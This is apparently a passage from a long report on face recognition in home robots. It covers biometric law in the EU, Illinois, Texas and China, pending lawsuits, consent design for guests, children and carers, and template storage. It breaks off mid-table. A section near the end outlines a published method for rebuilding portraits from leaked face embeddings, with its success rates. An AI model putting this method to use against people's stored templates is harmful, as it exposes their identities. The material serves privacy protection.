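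Two designs discussed earlier could conflict with these rules. SUMMER saves pictures when a scene shows strong emotion, which may count as emotion recognition if the software infers the emotion from people's faces or voices. In a care home, such a robot might also analyse the staff, which could bring it under the workplace ban. Separate face thresholds for different ethnic groups could fall under the ban in the last row.

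A business that uses emotion recognition must also tell the people exposed to it that it is in use. This duty took effect on 2 August 2026, and the Commission did not propose to delay it.

### Illinois: written consent and private lawsuits

The United States has no general federal law on biometric data. The strictest state law is Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), from 2008. It covers voiceprints and scans of face geometry, among other identifiers, and requires a private company to:

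1. publish a written policy with a retention schedule, and destroy the data once their purpose is fulfilled or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first
2. tell the person in writing that it is collecting or storing the data, and for what purpose and how long
3. obtain a written release from the person, or from their legally authorised representative, before collecting anything.

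Since 2024 an electronic signature has counted as a written release, so a manufacturer can get the release through an app, but the owner's signature doesn't cover anyone else.

Unlike the GDPR, BIPA has no household exemption, and its definition of a "private entity" includes individuals. A robot's owner could therefore be liable in theory, although a plaintiff has much more reason to sue the manufacturer. BIPA's definition of biometric identifiers excludes photographs and physical descriptions such as height and hair colour, so it probably wouldn't cover the notes on clothes and hair that Pepper used in its guessing game.

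BIPA is powerful because people can sue under it without waiting for a regulator to act. A court can award $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one, or the actual damages if they are higher. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), a mother sued after a theme park took her 14-year-old son's thumbprint for a season pass. The Illinois Supreme Court ruled that a person can sue over a breach of BIPA without showing any further harm.

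Four years later, in *Cothron v. White Castle*, the same court ruled that a new claim arises with every scan. White Castle, a restaurant chain whose staff used fingerprints to access computers and payslips, estimated that damages for up to 9,500 employees could exceed $17 billion. The state legislature changed the law in August 2024, so a person can now recover damages only once when a company repeatedly collects the same identifier in the same way.

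This reduces the possible damages for negligent collection from $200,000 to $1,000 when a robot scans a visitor 200 times without consent. But if a manufacturer sells 10,000 robots in Illinois and each unlawfully scans five people's faces, the damages come to $50 million for negligence or $250 million for recklessness.

Where the software stores templates also matters in Illinois. In *Barnett v. Apple* (2022), an Illinois appeals court rejected a claim over Face ID and Touch ID because the data stayed on users' devices, under their control. The maker of a robot that works the same way could use this argument, but *Barnett* involved people who had chosen to enrol themselves, not visitors.

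For visitors whom the robot scans but doesn't enrol, a relevant case is *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), in which a federal appeals court rejected a claim by someone who didn't use Facebook but appeared in friends' photos. The court decided that the numbers Facebook had computed from the person's face to look for a match were not biometric identifiers, because Facebook could not identify the person from them. The ruling gives some support to a robot that immediately deletes unknown visitors' embeddings, but much less to one that stores them to recognise the same visitors next week. Illinois state courts don't have to follow the decision.

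### Texas and the federal children's rule

Texas also requires companies to inform people and get their consent before capturing face geometry or voiceprints for a commercial purpose. The consent doesn't have to be in writing. Only the state's attorney general can sue, but the penalty can reach $25,000 per violation. Since January 2026, the law has specified that a picture online doesn't count as consent unless the person in it made it public. If a robot learned faces from a friend's tagged photos, as FaceBots did from Facebook, those photos would not count as consent.

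The Texas law can be costly for companies even without private lawsuits. In 2022 the attorney general sued Google over face and voice data from several products, including the Nest Hub Max, a smart display that recognises members of a household. Google agreed in 2025 to pay $1.375 billion to settle this and two other privacy cases, without admitting wrongdoing.

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule further protects children under 13. It applies to online services directed to children, and to other services whose operators know they are collecting a child's personal information. Operators must notify parents and obtain verifiable parental consent. The amended rule lists face templates and voiceprints as personal information, prohibits indefinite retention and requires separate parental consent for most disclosures to third parties. Companies had to comply with the amendments by 22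 April 2026.

The rule clearly covers a robot sold as a children's toy. A companion robot for older adults may not be directed to children, but its maker could still learn that it is collecting a child's data if the enrolment screen asks for a date of birth. Leaving out the question is a poor solution because the robot could not then stop a child from enrolling.

### China: keep faces on the device

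China's rules on the security of face recognition took effect on 1 June 2025. Companies may use the technology only for a specific purpose and when it is sufficiently necessary. If another method can achieve the same purpose, they can't make face recognition the only way to verify someone, and they must offer a reasonable alternative to anyone who refuses. A parent or guardian must consent for children under 14.

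The most useful contrast between Chinese and American law is where face data is stored by default. In China, face information must stay on the recognition device unless another law allows a company to send it over the internet or the person gives separate consent. Illinois's BIPA allows cloud storage with the right release. A robot that keeps face data on the device by default, as China requires, would also be in a stronger legal position in Illinois and the EU.

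China's general privacy law exempts people who handle data for personal or household purposes, much as the GDPR does. China also requires a company to register with the authorities once it stores the face information of 100,000 people. A manufacturer that stores faces from many homes in a central database might reach that number.

### Leaving features out of some places

Some manufacturers avoid the strictest laws by withholding features or products. Ring does not offer its face recognition feature, Familiar Faces, in Illinois, Texas or Portland, Oregon. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which questioned Ring, regards this as a strong sign that the feature would not survive legal scrutiny there. Google has also switched off recognition of familiar faces in Illinois, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Face on File* (2026). Sony does not sell its robot dog aibo, which learns to recognise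 people's faces, in Illinois.

Withdrawing the whole robot seems excessive if it can greet people and remember names tapped on its screen without face recognition. Switching off the recognition keeps most of the benefit, but the manufacturer must make sure the software stops computing face embeddings and doesn't just hide the names on the screen.

The restrictions can also go further than the law requires. Portland bans private companies from using face recognition in places open to the public, such as shops, but the ban doesn't cover private homes. A restriction based on the buyer's address may fail when the owner moves or takes a small robot on holiday, so the robot should check its location again when it joins a new network.

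### The current lawsuits

The following American cases concern doorbells, cameras and delivery robots, not home companion robots. The allegations remain unproven, but they show which design choices lead to lawsuits.

Charles Sigwalt, a Virginia resident, sued Amazon and Ring in federal court in Washington state on 1 June 2026. The complaint in *Sigwalt v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2026) alleges that Ring's Familiar Faces feature collected Sigwalt's face data without consent during visits to friends and relatives. Sigwalt argues that the feature has to scan every face in view to identify the familiar ones.

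Sigwalt could not rely on an equivalent of BIPA. Biometric Update's *Amazon Ring sued over facial recognition feature as privacy fight moves to federal court* lists claims under Virginia's laws on consumer protection, computer crime and the use of a person's likeness, and claims for intrusion on privacy, negligence and unjust enrichment. The proposed class covers everyone in the United States whose face data the feature collected.

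Amazon and Ring have asked the court to dismiss the case. They argue that the plaintiffs have not shown that Ring processed their own faces, and that broad state laws can't create biometric claims that lawmakers did not authorise (Kimery, 2026, *Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy lawsuit*).

The first argument is hard for bystanders to answer because they usually can't tell which cameras have recognition switched on. The plaintiffs' lawyers could presumably ask the people Sigwalt visited, but a courier with 150 stops a day could not easily ask every household. If courts require proof at this early stage, a company may benefit from giving bystanders no notice.

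The second argument looks stronger, at least in Virginia. The state's consumer privacy law requires consent for some uses of biometric data, but only the attorney general can enforce it. Its definition of biometric data also excludes data generated from photos and videos. The plaintiffs can reply that older laws on privacy and computer misuse still apply to new technology. TNW's *Amazon’s Ring is sued over its Familiar Faces facial-recognition feature* notes that an earlier biometric suit against Ring survived a motion to dismiss in 2022. But that case relied on BIPA, so it offers little help here.

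The plaintiffs filed an amended complaint within about a week of the original, according to MLex's *Plaintiffs file amended US privacy claims over Amazon Ring* (2026). Hagens Berman, a law firm for the plaintiffs, now lists the case on its website as *Ortega v. Amazon.com*. The latest known step is the request to dismiss, reported on 22 September, and no ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

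Google faces similar claims over its Nest cameras and doorbells. Three groups of plaintiffs sued in California in June and July 2026, and on 4 September Judge Edward Davila combined their cases as *In re Nest Privacy Litigation*. The main allegation, according to Levine (2026) in *Google Nest Facial Recognition Lawsuits Over Familiar Faces*, is that the devices scan and store every passing face, including children's, whether or not it matches someone the owner has labelled. The plaintiffs had until 19 October to file a single amended complaint. As of early October, the court had not certified a class, and there was no settlement or finding of liability.

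The Nest complaint also alleges that Google disables the feature in Illinois because it knows the practice is legally sensitive. Sigwalt's complaint makes a similar allegation about Ring. Disabling the feature in one state makes it harder for a company to argue that it can't switch it off, but obeying a strict law there doesn't prove that the company breaks a looser one elsewhere.

Two newer BIPA cases involve robots. On 9 October 2026, customers sued Coco Robotics and Serve Robotics in Cook County, Illinois. Oberoi's *Lawsuits accuse Chicago delivery robot companies of collecting customers’ hands and face data* reports allegations that the companies' delivery robots used cameras and LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light, to scan the faces and hands of people collecting food. The complaints also allege that the robots scan people on pavements and that the companies share data with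 third parties for AI training. Neither customer had asked for delivery by robot, according to TechRadar's *'Sidewalk surveillance'*.

Both companies deny the claims. Coco says it has not collected biometric data in Chicago, while Serve says its systems don't identify people or create biometric profiles. The cases are at an early stage, and the courts have not yet tested either side's account.

The most important issue for home robots is whether software can break BIPA by measuring the shape of a face without trying to recognise anyone. Many robots use depth sensors to avoid bumping into people, so if the plaintiffs win on this point, even a robot with no recognition feature could need written releases in Illinois. *Zellmer* gives the companies a good counterargument, because the court in that case found that data that couldn't identify anyone were not biometric identifiers. Serve's defence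 would be weaker if its stored recordings, or its partners', turned out to include face templates.

### One grandchild in Illinois and Germany

Suppose Ruth lives in Illinois and has a companion robot that matches faces in its manufacturer's cloud. Her six-year-old granddaughter Mia visits every Sunday, and Ruth wants the robot to greet Mia by name.

The manufacturer needs a written release from Mia's parent or guardian before the robot creates her template. Ruth can sign it only if she is Mia's legal guardian. The manufacturer must also give written notice of the purpose and storage period, and publish its retention policy. If Ruth's profile for Mia includes her age, the manufacturer probably knows it is collecting a young child's data, so it should also follow the federal rule on parental consent. One well-designed form could meet both requirements.

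Ruth's acceptance of the robot's terms when she bought it doesn't solve the problem. The law firm Willkie describes 2019 lawsuits in which children objected to Amazon's Alexa making recordings in their homes. Amazon argued that an arbitration clause their parents had accepted also bound the children, but the court ruled for the children. Those cases concerned voices and a different legal question, but a grandmother's agreement is an even weaker basis for binding a child than a parent's.

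If the robot analyses every face that comes through the door, it will compute Mia's embedding before anyone has signed a release. The manufacturer could cite *Zellmer* if the robot deletes that embedding at once, but it would be safer to keep recognition off until Ruth starts it for someone who has agreed. Without a release, the manufacturer risks $1,000 or $5,000 in damages for collecting Mia's face data, however many Sundays she visits. Sending the data to another company without consent could add a separate violation.

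Ruth then moves to Germany and takes the robot with her. Her use of it at home probably falls within the household exemption, so she doesn't need Mia's consent under the GDPR. The manufacturer can't rely on that exemption for its cloud service, so it needs explicit consent from Mia's parents, who must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. The Illinois release may not be specific enough, so the manufacturer should ask the parents again and delete the old template if they refuse.

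If the robot searches for faces without people's active involvement, the manufacturer also has to prepare for the AI Act's high-risk duties. Letting Ruth select Mia before the robot checks Mia's face would bring the system closer to verification. A feature that tries to tell whether Mia is sad is high-risk in its own right.

Germany also has a rule about devices that look like everyday objects but can secretly record people. In 2017 its telecommunications regulator banned Cayla, a talking doll with a concealed microphone and a wireless connection. A robot with an obvious camera and a recording light should comply, but one that looks like a soft toy and hides its camera might not.

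A robot that does all its matching on the device would be easier to defend in both Illinois and Germany. In Illinois, its manufacturer could cite *Barnett*, although Mia, Ruth's visiting granddaughter, never chose to enrol. In Germany, it could argue that Ruth alone is processing the data and that the household exemption covers her. But if the robot only has to greet Mia on Sundays, Ruth could tap "Mia" on the screen, and the robot would not need to analyse Mia's face.

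## Asking household members, guests and children for consent

Mia's parents can decide about face recognition before her first visit, but most visitors don't get to decide in advance. As in the hotel example, a robot that searches its templates has to analyse a visitor's face before it can check whether the visitor has agreed to that analysis.

### Ways round the ordering problem

The robot can compare every face it sees with its stored faces and immediately discard any embedding that matches nobody. This is easy for residents, but the robot still analyses every visitor. It also keeps the embedding of any visitor it mistakes for a resident.

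The robot could instead ask for a name first, and use the camera only if the name is on its list. The strictest option is to leave recognition off until someone presses a button or says a phrase such as "It's me".

The table applies the three designs to the earlier example of four residents, 950 encounters with residents and 50 with visitors. The name check has the same error rates as before (20% missed matches and 1% false matches).

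| Design | Visitor encounters in which the robot analyses a face without agreement | What residents have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Search every face, discard non-matches | 50 | Nothing |
| Ask for a name first | 50 × (1 − 0.99⁴), or about 2 | Give their name 950 times, and use another method about 190 times |
| Start only on request | 0, unless a visitor starts it by mistake | Press a button or say a phrase 950 times |

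The best default is to start recognition only on request. This takes little effort from residents, and the robot doesn't need a record of who has refused. A robot that searches every face would have to store the faces of people who have refused in order to recognise them.

*When to Say "Hi"* (Schiffmann, Struth and colleagues, 2025) describes a talking robot head in a Bonn museum that stayed idle until a visitor pressed a red buzzer to accept video and audio recording. A poster explained the data protection terms, and the robot reminded people who had not pressed the buzzer. The robot can't tell from the buzzer who pressed it, so a friend who follows the visitor in may not have agreed to be recorded. A home robot can reduce this risk by using face detection to wait until only one face is in view.

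Some robots ask for consent at the end of an interaction. The one in *From Framework to Reliable Practice* (2025) asks for a name and email address, which people may decline to give. It then reviews what it has collected and asks whether to save or discard it. This is a good second check because people know by then what they have said, but it comes too late to be the only question about face recognition.

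### How three robots asked

Sanbot, the robot that welcomed people to a computer science department, sent a picture of each arrival to a server before asking anything. If the server found no match, the robot asked for the person's name. It then asked, "Do you want me to remember you the next time i see you?" before taking another picture. According to Botta and colleagues, a separate program analysed a continuous stream of frames for emotions during the conversation. The program also estimated the person's age and gender, and the system stored both without asking.

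SUMMER starts remembering a person only after they voluntarily give their name, and it can permanently delete profiles and memories on request. Kang and colleagues present this as a privacy protection, but they don't describe a separate request for consent to recognise faces.

RoboCafé made customers scroll through a full consent form. They could then accept recording for research and publication, accept it for research only, or decline it. Those who declined could not order coffee. Pineda and colleagues set one camera to start recording when somebody approached the kiosk, so it could record people before they had read the form. The form covered only the person ordering, although customers often had other people with them.

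| | Sanbot | SUMMER | RoboCafé |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed? | Poorly: the question doesn't mention faces, a server or emotions | Poorly: giving a name reveals nothing about what the robot stores | Well for the customer, if they read the form; not for companions |
| Specific? | No: one question covers the picture and the whole profile | No: one act starts all the memory | Partly: separate choices for research, publication and quotation |
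| Free? | Fairly: people can say no, but only after the first picture | Fairly: people can withhold their name | No: refusing means no coffee |
| Easy to withdraw? | The paper describes no way to do it | Yes, if people know they can ask | The paper describes no way to do it at the kiosk |

RoboCafé's rule is easier to defend in an experiment, where the recordings are the purpose, than it would be in a home. A home robot could combine the best part of each design: Sanbot's plain question, RoboCafé's separate choices and SUMMER's deletion on request.

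### Does giving a name mean agreeing to face storage?

Giving a robot your name is arguably a form of consent, since nobody has to do it and a person who introduces themselves probably expects the robot to use the name. People would also find it tiresome if every machine in their home had to ask about everything. *When Exceptions are the Norm* (2019), which discusses consent in human-robot interaction, asks whether a robot vacuum cleaner may presume that people in a home have consented when they haven't said so.

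People give their names out of politeness, so "Hello, I'm Peter" doesn't imply permission to store a face template. A person can give a false name or stop using one, as many RoboCafé customers did, but can't easily change their face. A robot can reasonably take a name as permission to use that name for the rest of the visit, but it needs to ask separately before storing a face, as the law requires in many places.

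Seymour, Coté and Such (2022), in *Can you meaningfully consent in eight seconds?*, examined how Amazon's Alexa asks aloud for permission to share data in the middle of a conversation, and argue that asking "on the fly" can undermine informed consent. According to *Consent on the Fly* (2022), Alexa halts the task until the user answers, asks again after eight seconds of silence and doesn't explain how to withdraw consent. The paper's sample exchange takes about 20 seconds but mentions only the name of the service and the permissions requested.

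The participants in *Legal Obligation and Ethical Best Practice* (2023) agreed that spoken consent should require a clear affirmative statement and include an explanation of how to withdraw, and that a voice command should be enough to revoke it.

### Saying no to a friendly robot

People may find it harder to refuse consent to a robot than on a form. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people did dull tasks and knew they could quit at any time. When they tried to quit, a robot prodded them to continue, and almost half obeyed. Another robot got people to disclose intimate information by first telling them "secrets" of its own.

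In *Believing in BERT* (2016), a robot that had dropped an egg apologised with a sad face and later asked participants whether it had got the job. One said that refusing seemed appropriate, "but I felt really bad saying it". He thought the robot looked sad at his answer, although it wasn't programmed to react. Five participants felt more put on the spot because they couldn't qualify their answers.

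By contrast, *Too good to be true* (2024) found that people reject free gifts from robots because they suspect bad intentions, although one woman accepted a cookie "because it was polite". In the research summarised in *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025), several experiments found that making a robot more human-like had no significant effect on whether people complied with it, while others found that social or emotional wording increased compliance.

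None of these experiments tested consent to face recognition, so the size of the effect there is unknown. The wording seems to matter more than the robot's shape, and it is easier to change. "I'd love to remember you!" is a poor way to ask. *Computers as Bad Social Actors* (2023) discusses Lacey and Caudwell's stronger argument that the cuteness of home robots is a manipulative design that hides intrusions on privacy. That seems too strong for a robot that asks fairly, but there is more reason for a cute robot to ask on a screen, in neutral words, and accept the first "no".

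### The owner's claim and the bystander's

Owners can reasonably say that they decide what happens in their own home. They paid for the robot, they may depend on it, and a guest is free to leave. An employer in Jordan, quoted in *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox* (Albayaydh, Flechais and Zhao, 2026), said more bluntly that if the law doesn't ban cameras at home, "I have the right to use them however I see fit". A domestic worker in the same research said, "Nobody asked me... the camera was just there."

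Guests and people who work in a home can argue that being there doesn't entitle the household to keep a record of their faces. They gain little from being recognised and can't check what the robot keeps.

Owners and bystanders may agree more than these quotes suggest. In *Who Cares?*, Frik, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked 761 people in the US to judge how smart-home devices shared data about bystanders. Some imagined being the owner and others the bystander, and the two groups' judgements did not differ significantly. Their judgements depended most on who received the data and for what purpose. This suggests that many owners would accept limits they would want as guests, though it doesn't prove that owners and bystanders agree, and participants only imagined their roles.

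The owner's claim justifies having the robot and letting it detect that someone is there, but not storing a guest's face without asking, because the guest can tap a name instead and the owner loses almost nothing.

In *You offer privacy like you offer tea* (Marky, Gerber and colleagues, 2022), six of the 21 hosts interviewed said guests could change privacy settings, but only to make them stricter. A similar rule would be useful for a robot. Anyone present could pause face recognition, but only the person concerned, or a child's parent, could allow it for a particular face.

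### Guests

Marky, Prange and colleagues found in *You just can't know about everything* (2020) that visitors often want the same privacy as owners but can't judge what a device does or express what they want. *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (2025) found that major brands whose privacy policies mentioned bystanders usually tried to shift all responsibility to the owner and offered almost no practical tools.

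Any privacy tool for guests has to be simple. In the 2022 interviews, 17 hosts wanted it to take little effort for themselves, and 13 wanted it to take little effort for their guests. Six objected to guests having to give extra data, such as contact details, to get protection. An opt-out list would raise the same objection because it would need guests' names or faces. A robot that leaves recognition off by default would avoid this problem.

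The 264 guests surveyed for the same research valued being able to see whether the protection was working, which can conflict with hosts' wish for attractive rooms. A cover that slides over the robot's camera is clear and fairly discreet, but it doesn't help people who can't see it. A blind participant in *I was Confused by It; It was Confused by Me* (2022) found it distressing "that somebody else is watching you when you can't be watching them". So the robot should also announce when recognition starts and answer the question "Are you recognising faces?"

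### Partners and other residents

Unlike a guest, a partner who didn't choose the robot can't avoid it by going home. *Investigating Bystander Privacy in Chinese Smart Home Apps* (2026) summarises evidence that family and friends worry less than strangers about how an owner uses their data. But according to Frik and colleagues, Chiang and colleagues found that people had the strictest consent requirements for devices owned by someone they lived with. These findings are compatible, because people can trust a partner and still expect to be asked for consent.

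One person often controls a household's devices. A participant in *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2026) said their father had the only administrator account for the family's cameras and saw himself as head of the household. *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) warns that domestic abusers could misuse robots at home. A record of recognised faces would let an abuser see when a partner came and went.

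The buyer should not be able to enrol another adult, especially from old photos. Each adult should receive the consent request on their own phone, where they can answer without the buyer watching. They should also be able to delete their own template without the buyer's approval.

### Children

A parent or guardian should decide for a young child, but the child's answer matters too. The robot can ask in simple words, such as "Shall I learn what your face looks like?", and accept a "no" even if the parent has agreed. Both a teenager and their parent should have to agree. Children's templates need regular replacement, so each new set of pictures is a natural time to ask again.

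Berzuk and colleagues point out that children tell robots secrets they would not tell an adult. A child's "yes" to a robot they regard as a friend is therefore weak evidence that they understand what they are agreeing to. A parent's permission to store a child's face shouldn't automatically let the parent read the child's conversations. He and colleagues found in UK interviews that some employers had asked domestic workers to monitor what children said to smart speakers. One worker called this an intrusion on both her privacy and the child's.

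Parents need a real choice as well. Berzuk and colleagues give the example of a robot for an autistic child, whose parents may feel they have to accept whatever terms come with it. If the robot's exercises work without face recognition, the parents should be able to refuse face recognition and keep the exercises.

### People with dementia

People with dementia may benefit most from a robot that recognises them, since a card or PIN is hard to manage, but they may also be least able to understand what they are agreeing to. Experts in the focus groups for *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* questioned whether nursing-home patients can give informed consent.

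A single signature is not enough for consent because, as *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) explains, cognitive changes, rotating staff and visiting relatives all complicate ongoing agreement. Some older people feel safer when a device monitors them, while others reject sensing that could help them, so neither monitoring nor its absence should be the default for everyone.

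It is best to ask for consent early, while the person can still explain what they want, and to record the reasons. Later, a legal representative can agree on their behalf, but the robot should still briefly remind the person at each session, such as by saying "I'm using your face to recognise you. Is that all right?" If the person says no, turns away or seems upset, staff should switch recognition off for that day, whatever the representative has signed. If this happens repeatedly, staff should stop using recognition with that person.

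### Paid carers and cleaners

Domestic workers may consent because they are afraid to refuse. He et al. interviewed 18 domestic workers in the UK and describe their consent as "largely nominal". Some felt unable to refuse jobs with intrusive surveillance because they might lose their income, their visa or future placements. An activist in Jordan told Albayaydh et al. that workers' apparent acceptance is often a matter of survival.

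Not every worker objects. Cobb and Bhagavatula (2021) found that people without smart devices were often uncomfortable imagining them in their own homes, but worried less about devices in homes they entered for work. Some of the UK workers also valued cameras as evidence in disputes. But a short repair visit is very different from living in an employer's house, and recording evidence doesn't require a robot that recognises faces.

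A better consent form can't remove a worker's fear of losing their job, so the household should not enrol workers' faces. A carer who needs the robot can use a PIN instead, and their profile should be deleted when the job ends. One nanny found a previous worker's name still stored in her employer's smart speaker and worried that her own data would also be kept after she left.

### An enrolment dialogue

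In this example, Peter visits Daniel most Sundays and opens "Remember me" on the robot's screen. Recognition is off. The robot shows and reads out this explanation:

"I can remember you by a name you tap, by your face, or not at all. To use your face, I'd take a few pictures, turn them into numbers and keep the numbers on this robot. I'd use them only to recognise you and wouldn't share them. You can say 'Forget my face' at any time. If you say no, everything still works."

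That is 64 words, or about 26 seconds of speech, so the robot should not set a time limit for the answer. The screen can give further details, such as how long the robot keeps the data. The wording is true only if the manufacturer has built the robot to work as described.

| What Peter does | What the robot says | What the robot stores |
|---|---|---|
| Says "Yes, use my face" | "Thanks, Peter. Press the button when you're ready for the pictures." | His name and face template, once he presses it; the robot asks separately about conversations |
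| Says "Just my name" | "Fine. Tap 'Peter' when you visit." | His name and any preferences he chooses to save |
| Says "My face, but not what I say" | "All right. I'll recognise you, but I won't keep our conversations." | His name and face template |
| Says "No, thanks" | "No problem. What can I do for you?" | Nothing, not even the refusal |
| Says nothing, or gives an unclear answer | "We can leave it there. What can I do for you?" | Nothing |
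| Says "Forget my face" months later | "I've stopped using your face, and I'll delete the data. You can still tap your name." | His name and preferences, unless he wants those deleted too |

If Peter refuses, the robot doesn't raise the subject again, though he can reopen the menu himself. It should accept "Forget my face" without a PIN, because if someone else makes the request, Peter only needs to have new pictures taken. Deleting his saved conversations should require the PIN, since he couldn't get those back.

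Equal service means that Peter can use every function without face recognition. If he wants the robot to remember private conversations, he can tap his name and enter a PIN, as a resident would. He has one extra tap to make. The manufacturer can check that service is equal by testing every function with recognition switched off. Nobody has tested this dialogue, and a trial should measure how many people can explain afterwards what they agreed to, as well as how many say yes.

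## Storing, protecting and deleting face data

If Peter lets Daniel's robot recognise his face, the robot may store much more than his face template. A robot like SUMMER also stores pictures, names and past conversations, and many systems record when they recognised someone.

### What the template links together

| What the robot holds | What it reveals alone | What it reveals once a template links it to Peter |
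|---|---|---|
| Pictures | The inside of a home and anyone in view | What he looked like on each visit, and who was beside him |
| Template | Very little to someone reading the numbers | Whether any new picture shows him |
| Name | That someone called Peter visits | Whose face the template describes |
| Conversations | What somebody said | What he said, and to whom |
| Visit times | When the home had visitors | When he comes, how long he stays and who else is in |

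A stored record can identify someone even without a name. Suppose a robot stores an unknown person as "visitor 7", who comes on Tuesdays and Fridays at ten, when only Ruth is at home. Anyone who knows the carer's rota can work out that visitor 7 is the carer, and a burglar could learn when Ruth is alone. The ID itself can also reveal information. SUMMER's example, 251008_0001, appears to start with the date the robot first met the person, so a random number would be better.

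A robot needs to store face templates to recognise people, and it needs to store conversations to remember what they said. It doesn't need to log every match. Leaving out that log removes most of the record of who was at home, although dated conversations still show some of it.

### Matching on the robot or in the cloud

Sanbot, the robot in the Turin computer science department, sent its pictures to a server for matching. Many home cameras work the same way. According to Ring's support page *Familiar Faces (beta)*, Ring stores profiles and face data in the cloud, not on its doorbells and cameras. Amazon's other camera brand, Blink, describes the same arrangement in *AI Feature*.

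Google's *Learn about familiar face detection* explains that older Nest cameras store face data in the cloud, while newer ones keep it encrypted in their own memory. The newer cameras still recognise people across visits, so a home robot, which usually has a more powerful processor, should also be able to match faces without a server.

Cloud matching can also make other protections unavailable. Ring offers end-to-end encryption, which lets only the customer's own devices decrypt a video, but customers can't use it with Familiar Faces, presumably because Ring's servers need unencrypted images to match faces.

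The strongest argument for matching faces on the robot is that it limits the size of a possible leak. A template of 512 numbers takes up about 2 kilobytes, at four bytes per number. Templates for four people in each of 68,000 homes would take up about 0.56 gigabytes, which a thief could copy from a central server in minutes. If each robot stored its own templates, the thief would have to break into 68,000 robots to get the same data.

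Local storage has drawbacks. The family has to enrol again if the robot breaks, and anyone who takes over the robot may be able to read its templates. A flaw in the robot also remains until each owner installs an update, whereas a manufacturer can fix a cloud service for everyone at once. For a household, these problems seem smaller than those of a central database of faces.

### How long cameras keep faces that nobody has named

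Ring and Blink create a profile for every clear face their cameras detect, whether or not the owner names it, up to a limit of 50 profiles. These are the periods for which the camera makers keep face data:

| Camera | Where faces are stored | Unnamed faces | Named faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | Cloud | 30 days without recognition | 180 days without recognition |
| Blink | Cloud | 30 days without recognition | 180 days without recognition |
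| Nest, older models | Cloud | Not stated | Until the user deletes them |
| Nest, newer models | The camera's memory | Not stated | Until the user deletes them |

The Nest entries for named faces follow the retention statement from Nest, which lists the face library among the things users can delete themselves.

Ring's stated retention periods for face data have varied. In early November 2025, Ring told the Electronic Frontier Foundation that it removed unnamed faces after the customer's video storage period, which can be 30 to 180 days. Later that month, Amazon (2025) told US Senator Edward Markey that Ring removed unnamed faces after 30 days and kept named faces until the customer deleted them. The 30 and 180 days in the table come from the support page, which describes the released product.

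These periods are longer than they look because they count only days without recognition. The count restarts each time the camera recognises someone, so a postal worker who comes every week would never reach 30 days, and their face would still be in the library after two years, even though nobody had ever named it. This kind of storage has led to lawsuits, including the class action reported by Hale (2026) in *Ring has been collecting visitor's facial biometrics without consent*.

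Amazon tells people recorded by someone else's device to ask its owner to delete the recordings. This works for a visitor who knows the owner, but not for a courier. A home robot has no good reason to keep faces that have no name attached.

### Why a template is not anonymous

Anyone with a photo of Peter and the face model that produced a template can check whether the template is his, even though it contains no name and looks like a meaningless list of numbers. Many of these models are free to download. If someone compared a stolen template with photos of 1,000 local people at a false match rate (FMR) of 0.01%, there would be only 0.1 false matches on average, so a single match would probably be correct.

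Templates from two robots that use the same model can also be compared, so a thief could find the same visitor in several homes. A template reveals things about a person even if nobody identifies them. *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (Han, Li and Denzler, 2026) cites earlier research in which software estimated people's sex, age and race from their embeddings.

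### Rebuilding a face from its template

A template can also be turned back into a portrait. *LBFTI* (2026) presents one method for doing this and lists database leaks, insiders and intercepted transmissions as ways an attacker could get the template.

Han and colleagues used a public image generator that draws a face from an embedding. The generator accepts embeddings from only one face model, so they trained a small network to convert embeddings from other models:

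1. They computed two embeddings for each of a large set of public photos, one with the model under attack and one with the generator's own model.
2. They trained the converter to turn the first embedding into the second, by minimising the squared difference between its output and the correct numbers.
3. They passed "leaked" embeddings through the converter and the generator, which produced a realistic portrait in under three seconds.

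The attacker only has to be able to run pictures through the face model, which anyone can do if the model is open. They don't need a photo of the victim or any knowledge of how the model works inside.

Han and colleagues tried this on 1,000 celebrity portraits that the converter had not seen in training. They then measured how often four other face recognition systems accepted the generated face as the original person:

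| What leaked | Range across the four systems | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Template from the first ordinary model | 66% to 99% | 84% |
| Template from the second ordinary model | 58% to 95% | 77% |
| Template from the first model, computed from small news photos | 45% to 88% | 63% |

The four systems had loose thresholds, at which about 1% of pairs of different people would match. Fewer portraits would pass at the 0.01% rate suggested for a home, but Han and colleagues didn't test this. The third row is probably closest to the pictures a robot would take.

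Some face models disguise the picture before processing it to protect privacy, but this helped little because the embedding still describes the face. Attacks that rebuilt portraits from embeddings had average success rates of 68% to 84% against four such models. Splitting a template between servers isn't enough either, since about a third of the portraits rebuilt from less than 30% of its numbers still fooled one of the systems.

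The generator's own model is buffalo_l, which the care-home robot in *HARMONI* also uses. The generator could therefore use a template leaked from such a robot without converting it.

### What encryption and revocable templates achieve

Ordinary encryption protects templates on a stolen disk or in transit. But the software must normally decrypt a template to compare it, so encryption doesn't stop someone who controls the running system or is mistakenly given access by a server. The key should be stored in a secure chip on the robot, not in a file next to the templates.

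Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate a similarity score without decrypting the template. According to Han and colleagues, it takes a lot of computing power and makes recognition less accurate. The extra computing might be manageable for a household with four templates, but matching on the robot is simpler.

A revocable template is one that the software has scrambled with a secret rule. If it leaks, the manufacturer can cancel it and issue another with a new rule. For example, take the earlier template (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the new face (0.667, 0.667, 0.333), which scored 0.933. Suppose the secret rule swaps the first and third numbers and reverses the sign of the second. The template becomes (0, −0.8, 0.6) and the new face (0.333, −0.667, 0.667). Their dot product is

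0 × 0.333 + 0.8 × 0.667 + 0.6 × 0.667 = 0.933

If a simple rule transforms face templates without changing the match score, the robot can match faces without storing the original templates. Anyone who knows the rule can reverse it, so practical schemes also discard information, which can reduce accuracy.

Han and colleagues attacked three of these schemes, all applied to a model whose unprotected templates had an average success rate of 83%:

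| Protection | Range across the four systems | Average |
|---|---|---|
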